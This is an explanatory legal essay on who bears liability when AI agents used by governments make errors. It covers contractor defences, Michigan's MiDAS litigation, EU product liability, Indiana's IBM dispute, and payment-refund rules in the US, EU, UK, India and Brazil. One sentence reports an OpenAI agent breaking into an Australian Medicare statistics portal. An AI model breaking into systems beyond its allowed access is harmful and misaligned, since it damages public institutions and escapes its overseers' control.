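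*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) offers a similar defence to firms that make equipment for the government. A Marine pilot drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, although the federal contract required it to open outwards. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is not liable under state law for such a design if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the supplier warned the government about the dangers.

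In April 2026, the US Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* rejected contractors' attempt to extend *Boyle* much further. In 2016, a Taliban operative working for a subcontractor of Fluor, a military contractor, blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him, was permanently disabled. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise the bomber as its contract required. A lower court had barred Hencely's suit simply because it arose from combat. The justices voted six to three to allow it, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he complained about. Justice Alito dissented, arguing that state courts should not judge security arrangements in a war zone. That concern hardly applies to a benefits office.

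An AI agent built on a commercial model fits these defences badly. Justice Thomas's majority opinion in *Hencely* repeated two examples from *Boyle* in which a supplier generally has no defence. In one, the government bought a stock product. In the other, the contract specified an air conditioner's cooling capacity but not the safety feature that the victim says was missing. A ministry that buys an agent will usually specify the task, such as deciding child benefit claims, and leave the firm to decide how the software should read a payslip. A contractor would have a better argument if the agency had dictated the faulty rule, for instance by ordering it to average people's annual wages. Even then, *Yearsley* would not protect the contractor if the rule was unlawful. Both doctrines concern federal contracts, and state courts have their own rules for state contracts.

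Even if the contractor's defence fails, the citizen still needs a legal claim against the contractor. In most American states, a company is not liable in negligence for causing a stranger purely financial loss, without injury or property damage. Citizens can seldom enforce the government's contract either, because courts presume that members of the public benefit from such contracts only incidentally. People who lose benefits have therefore sued under section 1983, which allows suits over violations of federal rights, and have tried to show that the supplier was also exercising state power.

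### Michigan claimants against the suppliers

People whom Michigan's MiDAS system had accused of fraud sued three suppliers and nineteen agency staff in 2017, in *Cahoo v. SAS*. By 2021, two of the suppliers remained in the case. FAST Enterprises had configured its off-the-shelf software to make MiDAS, and CSG Government Solutions had managed the project.

FAST argued that section 1983 applies only to a "person" and that MiDAS was not one. The appeals court had already answered in 2019 that "MiDAS did not create itself". Both companies also argued that the agency had made the decisions. Judge David Lawson of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to dismiss the claims on that ground in March 2021, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. The agency had the final say, but a company can still be a legal cause of harm if the agency's response to the company's work was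 foreseeable.

The case against CSG was stronger. Michigan had relied on CSG's expertise to draft the tender document, which required a system that could decide issues "without staff intervention" and make decisions when people did not answer the questionnaire. CSG had also recommended averaging people's earnings when better information was missing. But it had urged the agency to make the questionnaire clearer by stating in the title that it concerned fraud and giving the amount at stake, and the agency had ignored that advice.

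FAST had less influence over policy than CSG, and Lawson found its argument more persuasive. Witnesses disagreed about whether FAST's staff had helped write the questionnaires, so he left that question for trial. FAST's contract counted against it because the company had agreed to develop the templates for the agency's letters and make sure they met legal requirements for delivery. The claimants could not sue FAST for breaking that promise, but they could use it as evidence of the responsibilities it had taken on.

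Finally, FAST argued that it had followed the agency's directions in good faith. Judge Lawson replied that this defence protects companies that rely on a law a court later strikes down. Michigan law at the time required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims, and software is not a representative. In January 2022 the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to reconsider.

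The trial court had refused to let the claimants sue on behalf of everyone MiDAS had accused, which left four people in the suit. In 2023 the appeals court granted the last two officials qualified immunity, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, because no earlier case had clearly established that the agency's conduct was unlawful. The agency had accused the four after their benefits had ended, sent them notices, and taken money only months or years later. Private companies cannot claim qualified immunity, so the claims against FAST and CSG were still pending after every official had left the case. The state had already agreed to pay $20 million over the same system.

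### When software is a product

European law gives injured people a more direct claim against manufacturers. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the EU market after 9 December 2026. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, it will make it easier to get compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. That is true for some kinds of harm, but few of them typically result from benefit errors.

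Under the directive, a manufacturer must pay for damage caused by a defective product even if it was not careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive counts software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it through the cloud, a point long disputed under the 1985 directive that it replaces. The new directive excludes free open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially.

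Anyone who develops a product, or has someone else make it and sells it under their own name, counts as its manufacturer. The contractor would be the manufacturer of the agent and the model provider would be the manufacturer of a component. A victim could claim the full amount from either. A component maker is not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the finished product's maker, so a model provider would argue that the contractor's instructions to the model caused the defect. A contractor that had substantially modified the model outside the provider's control could also count as the manufacturer of the modified model.

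A ministry that puts its own name on the agent might also count as a manufacturer, though the directive covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and a free government service may not be a commercial activity.

The directive's rules on proof would suit claims about AI agents well. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence while protecting trade secrets. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules designed to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise.

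Few benefit claimants will use these rules, because the directive defines damage as death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data not used for work. Its preamble excludes claims based only on pure economic loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination. A claimant therefore cannot sue under the directive for stopped payments, an invented debt or selection by nationality, however defective the agent's software.

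Some serious claims against suppliers remain possible. A person who developed a psychiatric illness after being issued a false debt, as many of Robodebt's victims say they did, could claim for the illness and the earnings she lost because of it. A disabled person who developed pressure sores after an agent wrongly cut her care hours might also have a claim, although the supplier would argue that the agency's decision caused the injury.

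False information is a harder case. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The Court held that bad advice does not make a printed newspaper a defective product, and the preamble to the new directive also excludes information. A claimant could argue that a chatbot's wrong answer is different because it is a software malfunction. No court has decided this under the new rules.

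The proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew in 2025, would have let each country decide which losses could be compensated. It might have helped claimants in France, where general fault law covers purely financial loss, but much less in Germany.

That leaves data protection law as the main way for a benefit claimant in Europe to recover damages from a contractor. A firm that handles personal data on a ministry's instructions is liable under Article 82 of the GDPR only if it broke the regulation's specific duties for such firms or departed from the ministry's instructions. If it did either, and this contributed to the damage, the claimant can seek full compensation from the firm or the ministry, and whichever pays can recover the other's share.

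### What Indiana recovered from IBM

Indiana's dispute with IBM shows how much a state can recover from a contractor and how long that can take. In December 2006 the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to automate its processing of applications for food stamps, Medicaid and other benefits (Associated Press, 2019). Under the plan, people would apply online or through call centres instead of meeting a caseworker in their county office.

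Problems began as soon as the state tried the system in a limited area. Applications rose in the 2008 recession, and natural disasters that year added to the strain. The state widened the scope of IBM's work eleven times through a formal change procedure. In September 2009 it decided to switch to a "hybrid" system that would bring back local offices and face-to-face contact, but it and IBM could not agree on a price for IBM to run it. In October the state gave notice that it was ending the contract.

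The state and IBM sued each other. The state first sought $170 million and IBM more than $52 million, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Supreme Court Rules For State Over IBM*. By the trial, IBM put the state's claim at $400 million.

The state lost the first trial in 2012. The judge wrote of "misguided government policy and overzealous corporate ambition" and thought that neither side deserved to win. He found that IBM's failures were not a "material" breach, meaning one serious enough to undermine the whole contract, and awarded the company about $62.7 million in fees and interest. The state's lawyers told Law360 (2012) that this contradicted evidence of poor performance that IBM had conceded. In 2016 the Indiana Supreme Court agreed with the state that the failures, taken together, were a material breach. It let IBM keep $49.5 million of the award, for equipment and for subcontracts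 that the state had taken over, and sent the case back for a judge to determine the damages.

The new judge awarded the state $125 million for the extra cost of moving to the hybrid system and $3 million for other losses, the contract's limits for direct and consequential damages. The judge then subtracted what the state owed IBM, which left IBM to pay $78.2 million. The Indiana Supreme Court's *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (2019) upheld that result nearly ten years after the state ended the contract.

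The outcome depended almost entirely on how the losses were classified. Justice Slaughter, dissenting in part, argued that IBM had never promised a hybrid system, so the extra cost of one was a consequential loss and fell under the $3 million ceiling. On his view, the state would have ended up owing IBM more than $46 million. A ministry that replaces a failed AI agent with human caseworkers could face the same argument, because it too would be buying something different from what it ordered.

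None of the $78.2 million was compensation for claimants, who were not parties to the case. The award was based on what the state had spent on a working system, and Indiana had no legal duty to share what it recovered. People whose applications the state had wrongly refused had to rely on their own appeals and separate litigation. In *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), the Indiana Supreme Court held that the state's refusal notices explained too little to satisfy due process, but that suit was against state officials. Suppliers can choose to pay victims. Fujitsu, which supplied the Horizon software to Britain's Post Office, has accepted a moral obligation to contribute.

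### Caps, indemnities and disclaimers

Indiana's ceilings added up to nearly 10 per cent of the contract's value. Model providers usually offer less. The standard business terms that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud published in 2025 limited each company's total liability to roughly what the customer had paid it in the previous twelve months, with some exceptions, and excluded indirect losses. The terms also disclaimed any promise of accurate output and left the customer to check whether it suited the purpose.

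The same companies promise to indemnify business customers, or cover their costs if someone else sues them. These promises mostly concern copyright and other intellectual property, so they don't help a ministry facing claims over wrongly stopped benefits. Standard terms often require the customer to indemnify the provider in return against claims arising from the customer's use of the model. US federal agencies generally cannot agree to this because the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids open-ended promises to spend money.

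Large public buyers can negotiate better terms, and the final contracts are often confidential. But when fees are tiny, a liability cap tied to them lets the buyer recover almost nothing. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to US federal agencies for $1 for the first year. An agency that accepted such a price with the standard cap could recover about a dollar.

Governments' own clauses do not always fill the gap. The standard US federal clause for commercial purchases exempts contractors from liability for consequential damages caused by defects in anything the government has accepted, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. The model AI clauses that a European group of public buyers updated in March 2025 require suppliers to manage risks, keep records and allow audits, but leave liability to the rest of the contract. An agency that adopts them would have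 good evidence of who caused an error, but might still have agreed to a low cap on damages.

### Should liability follow control?

A common proposal is to hold liable the party that could have prevented the error at the lowest cost, which economists of law call the cheapest cost avoider. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that firms that host or deploy a model should share it when their choices contribute to the harm.

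Different parties could have prevented the errors in the running case. Only the ministry could have required an official to approve each stoppage. The contractor could have tested the agent on payslips from people with irregular earnings, if the ministry had supplied realistic examples. Responsibility for the wrong answer about the pay rise is harder to assign. If the contractor had given the model an outdated rule, the mistake was the contractor's. If the model had been given the right rule but stated a different one, the provider could have made such errors less likely through better training, and the contractor could have blocked answers that did not match the rule.

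Providers have the most control when a model goes beyond its task or when they change it. A contractor may test an agent carefully and then find that it behaves differently after the provider replaces the model version. When a laboratory runs an agent itself, a government may be only the victim. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare statistics portal, and Stone (2026) complained in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that the company held almost all the evidence. But the ministry and the contractor usually have more control than the laboratory over a benefits agent's everyday mistakes, so Lior's starting point seems wrong for most of them.

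Suppliers argue that the agency decides how to use their product, as FAST did in Michigan. The argument has some force for a company that sells the same model to thousands of customers and cannot know how one ministry will phrase its instructions. It is much weaker for CSG, which advised the agency to use the method that went wrong. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to make AI companies pay regardless of fault if they see the technology as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove that a company tested, released or monitored its technology carelessly, while the standards for careful practice are still forming.

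Another objection is that liability raises prices. Justice Slaughter warned in the IBM case that companies might refuse to deal with Indiana, or charge more to cover unpredictable costs. He is probably right about the price. But when a government pays less because the supplier bears no risk, taxpayers or claimants bear it instead, and they cannot improve the software. A higher price is easier to defend when it gives the supplier a reason to test its software. The risk that small firms will stop bidding is more serious, because many governments already depend on a few vendors.

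Control of the system is a poor test for deciding whom a citizen should sue, because she cannot see who wrote the instructions or which model version was running. In *Cahoo*, it took four years of litigation just to establish that a jury should decide how much the suppliers had contributed. The test works better for recourse between the ministry and its suppliers, who have the logs, contracts and money to argue about causes after the victim has been paid. However, low liability caps undo much of this benefit by limiting how much the ministry can recover.

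### Bills on developer liability

American legislators are working on several versions of developer liability. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The bill would matter to an agency whose systems an agent had attacked, but it would not cover errors such as misreading a payslip.

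The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal law for defective design and inadequate warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would instead protect developers from civil claims over tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use with clients, provided that the developers publish certain information about how their models work. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

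States have split along similar lines. *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, by the legislative tracking firm MultiState, reports that bills in Illinois, New York and elsewhere would apply product liability to AI that is unreasonably dangerous or lacks adequate warnings. Some states propose joint liability for developers and the organisations that deploy their systems. Others offer a safe harbour to companies that follow recognised risk management practices, such as the framework from NIST, the federal standards agency. A safe harbour gives companies a clear standard to meet, but a company could follow every recommended practice and still release an agent that misreads payslips.

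The state bills closest to the parent's problem would make companies pay for financial losses caused by misleading answers from their customer service chatbots, a kind of loss that Europe's directive leaves out. But the bills target companies, and a state agency that ran the same chatbot could still plead immunity unless the legislature waived it.

### The parent and the firms behind the agent

If the parent lives in Germany, the new directive does not cover the 3,060 euros she lost on overdraft interest and a forced move, even if the contractor put the agent on the market after 9 December. If the stoppage caused depression that a doctor diagnosed, she could claim compensation for the depression from the contractor or, if the model itself was defective, from the model provider. Neither could rely on a liability cap in its contracts, because the directive does not let manufacturers limit their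 liability to injured people.

In an American state she would have a better claim against the contractor than the four remaining plaintiffs in *Cahoo* had, because the agent stopped her benefits in the middle of a payment period, whereas they lost money long after theirs had ended. If the agent did so without adequate notice or a chance to object, she could rely on Supreme Court rulings that go back to 1970. She would still have to show that the contractor's design made such a stoppage foreseeable. Section 1983 claims are also more practical for someone with a small loss because the court can order a losing defendant to pay the winner's lawyers.

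A ministry is unlikely to sue its contractor over the parent's 3,060 euros, so recourse matters mainly when the same error affects many people. Suppose the agent misread the records of 10,000 families, each lost that amount, and the ministry compensated them all. It would pay 30.6 million euros in addition to the arrears it already owed. Suppose also that the contractor's liability is capped at 5 million euros and the model provider's at 400,000 euros, the fees the contractor paid it that year.

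Even if the ministry and the contractor each recovered the maximum their contracts allowed, the ministry would bear 25.6 million euros, the contractor 4.6 million and the model provider 400,000, or about 1 per cent of the total. The split would be the same whether the contractor had skipped its tests or the model had a fault that affected every customer who used it to read payslips. If the ministry's contract capped the contractor's liability at 20 million euros, the ministry would bear 10.6 million and the contractor 19.6 million, while the model provider would still bear 400,000.

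## Payments made by an agent: who refunds a wrong transfer

When an agent takes money from a citizen's bank account, her bank may also have to put a mistake right. Payment law often makes the bank refund her first, whether or not anyone was careless, which is much easier for her than a negligence claim against the ministry. But the refund depends on how the payment went wrong. Legislators wrote the rules for thieves, fraudsters and faulty bank systems, and an agent that had permission to pay but paid too much fits none of these.

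### Theft, deception and bank error

Under most payment law, a payment is unauthorised if the account holder did not consent to it, as when a thief uses a stolen card. If she did consent, the payment is authorised, even if a fraudster lied to get her consent. Separate rules apply when the bank carries out a correct order wrongly, for instance by sending the money twice.

In the United States, Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, bases a customer's liability for unauthorised payments on how quickly she reports them. If she loses her debit card and tells the bank within two business days of finding out, she bears at most $50. If she takes longer, she bears at most $500. If she fails to report an unauthorised payment within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that lists it, she also bears whatever the thief takes from then until she does. For example,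 if a thief takes $100 in the two business days after she discovers the loss and $600 over the following week before she calls the bank, she bears $500 and the bank refunds $200. Carelessness does not raise these limits, even if she wrote her PIN on the card.

The EU's Payment Services Directive of 2015 requires the bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has good reason to suspect the customer of fraud. The customer bears up to 50 euros of the loss if someone used a lost or stolen card, and all of it if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. She must report the payment promptly, and within 13 months at the latest. Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU, but with £35 in place of the 50-euro limit.

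The rules on bank errors are simpler, because the bank has to correct its own mistakes. Under the directive, it must restore the account to the state it would have been in without the error, including any charges and interest. An American bank normally has 10 business days to investigate a reported error, or up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the money. But a bank that sends money to the account number in the customer's order has carried out the order correctly, even if the number was wrong. European banks then only have to make reasonable efforts to recover the money.

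Customers tricked into making a transfer have traditionally had the weakest claim to a refund. In 2018 fraudsters persuaded Fiona Philipp to move £700,000 from Barclays to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. She argued that the bank should have stopped her. In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank's basic duty is to carry out its customer's instructions, and that regulators and Parliament must decide whether banks should reimburse victims.

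British regulators had already decided that banks should refund victims of this kind of fraud, at least for domestic transfers. Since 7 October 2024, a bank has normally had to refund a customer within five business days if a fraudster tricked her into making a transfer, and the firm that received the money has to pay half. The refund is capped at £85,000, and the bank may deduct up to £100. With the full deduction, a customer who loses £1,000 gets £900 back, and each firm pays £450. The equal split gives the receiving firm a reason to close fraudsters' accounts. The regulator had planned a cap of £415,000 but lowered it shortly before the scheme started. The scheme would still not cover Philipp's loss because the money went abroad.

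The EU is moving more cautiously. The European Commission proposed a new payment services regulation and directive in June 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in November 2025. The Commission proposed refunds for people tricked by someone posing as their bank, but not for those tricked by someone posing as a ministry. The new rules will apply only after a transition period, so the 2015 directive still governs payments.

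| What went wrong | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief paid without the customer's consent | Customer bears up to $50 or $500, and more after 60 days | Customer bears up to €50, or everything if grossly negligent | Customer bears up to £35, or everything if grossly negligent |
| A fraudster tricked her into paying | Usually the customer bears the loss | Usually the customer bears the loss | The two firms share a refund of up to £85,000 |
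| The bank carried out her order wrongly | Bank | Bank | Bank |
| An agent with her permission paid too much | Usually the customer, as against the bank | Unsettled | Unsettled |

### Permission given in advance

Regulation E has an exclusion that is important for agents. If a customer has "furnished" someone with the means of access to her account, that person's payments do not count as unauthorised until she tells the bank she has withdrawn permission. The official commentary gives the example of a relative or colleague who exceeds the customer's permission. The customer is fully liable for those payments, even if her instructions were clear.

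Software is not a person, but the regulation's definition of a person includes companies and government agencies, so the exclusion can apply to whoever runs the agent. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the US law firm Goodwin, treats it as largely settled that a user who gives her credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for the resulting transfers, unless she had told the bank that she had revoked permission or the bank broke its own security procedures. Goodwin considers the dispute between the user and the platform that made the payment harder. Mondaq's copy of the article notes that existing law does not resolve that dispute when an agent allegedly exceeds its authority.

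American regulators have taken the view that a customer who gives her login details to a fraudster has not furnished access, because he obtained them by deceit. Someone who gives her details to a criminal posing as the state's benefits agent can therefore get her money back from the bank, while someone whose real state agent pays the wrong amount cannot. This is an odd result, but the rule makes sense from the bank's side, because the bank has no way of knowing what the customer told the agent to do. A customer can still tell the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments, for instance if it starts paying the same bill every day, and the bank is responsible for any it lets through afterwards.

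European law does not have the American exclusion. The directive treats a payment as authorised if the customer consented to it in the form agreed with her bank, and she can consent to a series of payments in advance. It has no special rule for a representative who exceeds the customer's instructions. If she agreed only to one payment of 120 euros to one authority, she can fairly argue that she never consented to another. But if she agreed that the agent could pay her fines as they fell due, the bank can fairly argue that she consented to the disputed payment. National law on representation would probably decide many of these cases, and could protect a bank that reasonably believed the agent had permission.

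The security checks will often matter more than the wording. For most electronic payments, EU law requires the customer to prove her identity in two ways, such as with her phone and a fingerprint, and ties the approval to a particular amount and payee. An agent could prepare the payment, but she would have to approve it. If she approves a duplicate without noticing, she has authorised it. Banks can skip the check for some payments, including many of up to 30 euros and those to people or bodies on her list of trusted payees. If the fines office is on that list, the agent could pay it again without her seeing an approval request.

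The directive contains a good model for agents. Licensed firms called payment initiation providers can start a payment from an account that a customer holds at a separate bank. If the payment was unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer by the end of the next business day, so she does not have to work out which company made the mistake. The provider has to prove that its own part of the process worked, and has to compensate the bank if the provider was responsible. This helps the customer only if the payment counts as unauthorised, and a payment that an agent makes by mistake may not count.

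Direct debits avoid the problem. Under the rules for euro direct debits, a customer can claim a refund within eight weeks without giving a reason, and British banks offer a similar guarantee. A citizen would therefore be safer if the fines office collected money by direct debit than if an agent sent the office the same sum for her.

The law firm Ashfords reports in *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* that the British government asked in July 2026 whether its rules on consent and unauthorised payments need to change for agents. Ashfords thinks the words "authorised" and "unauthorised" do not fully describe what can go wrong when software has discretion. That seems right, because a customer can want the agent to pay her fine but not want the particular payment it made.

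One reform would make banks refund agents' errors as they refund thefts. This would protect customers well, but banks cannot see the agent's instructions or reasoning, and they would probably respond by blocking agents. Goodwin points out that banks can already restrict or forbid agents' use of bank cards and logins. Another reform would keep the agent from moving money at all. In a note on agents in payments, the IMF discusses separating the system that decides on a payment from the one that executes it. A simple program could then reject a second payment of the same fine, whatever the agent had concluded. This would be cheap for a state platform, since the state knows which fines people have paid.

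### India's plans for UPI

India is furthest along in planning a national payment system that agents can use. Its Unified Payments Interface (UPI) lets people send money instantly between accounts at different banks, usually from a phone app. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which banks own, operates UPI. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, set up NPCI with the banks' association. NPCI (2026) reported 21.7 billion UPI payments in January 2026, worth about $312 billion. The International Monetary Fund ranked UPI the world's largest retail fast-payment system by number of transactions, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments* (2026).

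Two existing UPI features would carry agents' payments. One is UPI Circle, which NPCI launched in 2024. It lets an account holder give someone else, such as a child or an elderly parent, limited power to pay from her account. In October 2025 NPCI extended it to devices and software. Khaitan & Co's *Enabling Delegated Payments On UPI Rails* (2025) sets out the limits. Software can spend at most 5,000 rupees in one payment, 5,000 in total during the first 24 hours, and 15,000 in a month. It can pay only merchants within India, which rules out transfers to private individuals. The account holder must approve the link with two security checks and can remove it later. NPCI must also approve the software but had not yet published a list of what it would allow.

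Reserve Pay lets a customer set aside money in her own account for several later payments. Banks currently limit the amount to about $105 for up to 90 days, according to *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026). Reserve Pay and UPI Circle both reduce losses by limiting how much an agent can spend. An agent that misreads a 400-rupee bill as 40,000 rupees could not pay that amount through UPI Circle, but it could pay a 400-rupee bill 37 times in a month without reaching the monthly limit.

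NPCI planned to build on these features with a Unified Agentic Protocol to register and verify agents and check what each user had allowed them to do. People familiar with the plan expected frequent small purchases such as groceries to come first. Apetrei reports that they also told Reuters NPCI would introduce a liability framework, but they gave no details.

NPCI was due to launch its AI protocol for UPI on 10 September 2026 at a financial technology conference in Mumbai. Late the night before, the industry learned that NPCI had put the launch on hold while it waited for clearance from the Reserve Bank. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) cites five people aware of the decision, two of whom expected NPCI to spend the next few months resolving concerns before asking again. The concerns included user protection and potential liability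 when agents go wrong. It is understandable that the Reserve Bank wanted answers before launch, given how many people use UPI.

In June 2026 the payments company Pine Labs launched P3P, a protocol that lets a customer authorise an agent once, after which the agent pays through UPI without asking again. The first service to use it buys digital gold when the price reaches a level the user has chosen, according to ANI's *Pine Labs Launches AI Agentic Payment Protocol for Frictionless UPI Transactions* (2026). In late October, industry leaders at a panel on agents that included Visa, Amazon Pay and the payments firm Juspay were still calling for clear rules on authorisation and liability, according to Business Standard's *Agentic payments need clear consent and security rules* (2026). Amazon Pay's chief technology officer expected people to use agents for utility bills early on, because the risk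 is low and paying them is a nuisance. Fines and government fees are similar in both respects.

On 23 November the Reserve Bank proposed more controls for customers, including payment limits they set themselves and a "Stop Switch" that blocks money from leaving the account. The draft would also let a customer name a trusted person who must approve large transfers within an hour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes 'Trusted Person' Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026). But the approval rule would not apply to UPI transfers, payments to merchants or recurring payments, which are the kinds of payment agents would make.

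### The Reserve Bank's refund rules for 2027

India's refund rules will change for payments from 1 January 2027, under directions on customer liability that the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) issued to seven types of bank on 24 June 2026 (*Review of Framework of Limiting Customer Liability in Digital Transactions*, 2026). Accounts based on the March draft may give an earlier date, because RBI's draft directions for local area banks (2026) had a start date of 1 July 2026.

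The directions sort losses by who was at fault, but the customer does not have to prove any of it. The bank has to show that she is liable. RBI's final directions for rural co-operative banks (2026) set out these rules:

- If the bank was negligent, it refunds the whole payment, even if the customer never reported it. Negligence includes system malfunctions that lead to unauthorised payments.
- If the fault lies elsewhere in the payment system, for instance with a payment app or a phone company, the bank refunds the whole payment as long as the customer reports it within five calendar days. After that, the bank's own policy decides.
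- If the customer was negligent, for instance by sharing her PIN or ignoring a clear warning of a scam, she bears the loss until she reports it, apart from a new compensation scheme for small losses.
- The bank bears any unauthorised payment made after she reports the problem.

A refund must be dated to the original payment so that the customer loses no interest. The bank has 45 days to settle a complaint about a domestic payment and 60 days if the payment went abroad.

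Courts had already moved in this direction. In 2026, the Bombay High Court ordered HDFC Bank to repay about 3.8 million rupees to a customer whose phone number fraudsters had taken over. The use of the correct one-time password did not prove that the customer was negligent, according to Economic Laws Practice's *RBI Tightens Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Electronic Banking Transactions* (2026).

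The new compensation scheme for small losses covers customers who lose no more than 50,000 rupees to a fraud that their own negligence contributed to. It pays 85 per cent of the net loss or 25,000 rupees, whichever is lower. The Reserve Bank pays most of this, and the customer's bank and the bank that received the money share the rest. The figures below are for domestic payments where nothing is recovered from the fraudster.

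| Loss (rupees) | 85 per cent of the loss | Compensation | Reserve Bank's share | Share of each bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 17,000 | 17,000 | 13,000 | 2,000 |
| 40,000 | 34,000 | 25,000 | 19,118 | 2,941 |
| 50,000 | 42,500 | 25,000 | 19,118 | 2,941 |
| 50,001 | 42,501 | None | None | None |

The 25,000-rupee cap starts to matter at a loss of about 29,412 rupees. Compensation is based on the loss that remains after any money the customer has already recovered. If she loses 40,000 rupees and gets 15,000 back, she receives 85 per cent of the remaining 25,000, or 21,250. The sharp cut-off above 50,000 rupees is hard to defend, since one extra rupee of loss deprives the victim of 25,000 rupees in compensation. The scheme is also a limited experiment. Each person can use it only once in her life, must report the fraud within five days to both her bank and the national cybercrime portal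 or helpline, and can claim only for frauds in the first year.

### Whether an agent's honest mistake qualifies

The scheme covers fraud, so a bill that an agent pays twice by mistake does not seem to qualify. There is no fraudster to report to the cybercrime authorities. The scheme also requires the customer to have been negligent, and a customer who gave clear instructions was not. A customer who had shared her PIN with the agent might count as negligent, but she would still not have been defrauded.

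The rules on full refunds are more promising. The directions treat any unauthorised payment as "fraudulent", and unauthorised payments include those that result from a failure elsewhere in the payment system. That part of the definition doesn't require dishonesty, so a customer could claim a full refund if a fault in a payment app sent her money twice. She could argue that an agent connected to UPI is part of the same system, particularly if NPCI had registered it.

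Her bank would answer that she authorised the agent and that both payments were within her limits. The March draft supported the bank more clearly, because it defined an authorised payment to include one made by a third party that the customer had registered with the bank and approved through a standing instruction. The final directions leave out that definition, so the question is open, although the Reserve Bank may not have meant to change the answer. A ministry's own agent is even harder to treat as an outside party under the directions, because their examples are all payment or phone companies.

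In another change that matters for agents, the Reserve Bank removed the draft's explicit protection for customers "tricked into willingly sending money to a scammer". The final text covers payments that a fraudster makes with stolen credentials and payments that a customer makes under coercion. Economic Laws Practice thinks the new rules also cover customers whom fraudsters manipulate into paying, including through impersonation, but that reading seems generous given the removal.

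Suppose a fraudster sends a fake electricity bill and the agent pays it without the customer seeing it. Nobody stole her credentials or coerced her, so she would have to argue that the agent's failure to spot the fake was a fault elsewhere in the system. A British customer would have a similar problem, because Britain's scam refund rules cover consumers whom fraudsters deceive, and here the fraudster deceived the agent. Extending those rules to payments made by agents would be sensible, since the fraudster's method and the victim's loss are the same.

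The five-day limit may also cause trouble. Banks must send a text message for every payment above 500 rupees, but messages for smaller payments are optional. Someone whose agent makes dozens of small payments may not notice a wrong one until she reads her statement. She may also miss the texts the bank does send if she has asked the agent to deal with her messages.

India has a separate rule for payments that leave the customer's account but never arrive. The responsible company must reverse them automatically, usually by the next working day, or owe the customer 100 rupees a day, according to Economic Laws Practice's *Digital Banking in India Right Remedies* (2025). NPCI's rules for delegated payments include this rule. It works well for failed payments because nobody has to complain or prove anything, but it doesn't cover duplicate payments, since those do arrive.

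### Brazil's Pix and American benefit cards

Brazil's central bank runs Pix, the country's instant payment system. Since November 2021, Pix has had a special refund mechanism for fraud. The victim has 80 days to contest a payment. Her bank alerts the bank that received it, which freezes whatever money is still in the recipient's account, and the two banks have up to seven days to examine the case. If they find fraud, the victim gets the frozen money back. If the fraudster has emptied the account, she gets nothing unless more money comes in over the following 90 days. Fraudsters usually moved the money on within minutes, so since early 2026 banks have also had to trace it through the accounts it was moved to.

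The mechanism therefore returns the victim's own money if the banks can find it. Unlike the British rules, which make firms pay, it does not normally make a bank or the central bank pay, even though the state runs the payment system.

The mechanism also covers operational failures, such as a bank's system sending the same Pix payment twice. It does not cover a sender's own mistakes or disputes over purchases. If a Brazilian ministry's agent ordered the same payment twice, the banks would probably treat it as the sender's mistake, because their own systems had worked. The recipient could still send the money back with Pix's ordinary return function, and a recipient that was a public body would have no good reason to refuse.

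A government can exclude its own system from the general rules, as the United States did with benefit cards. States pay food stamps (now called SNAP) and other means-tested benefits onto payment cards. In 1994 the Federal Reserve decided that Regulation E would apply to these cards. States objected that they would have to pay for stolen benefits, and in 1996 Congress exempted means-tested programmes run by state and local governments. Unemployment benefits are not means-tested, so prepaid cards for them generally keep Regulation E's protection.

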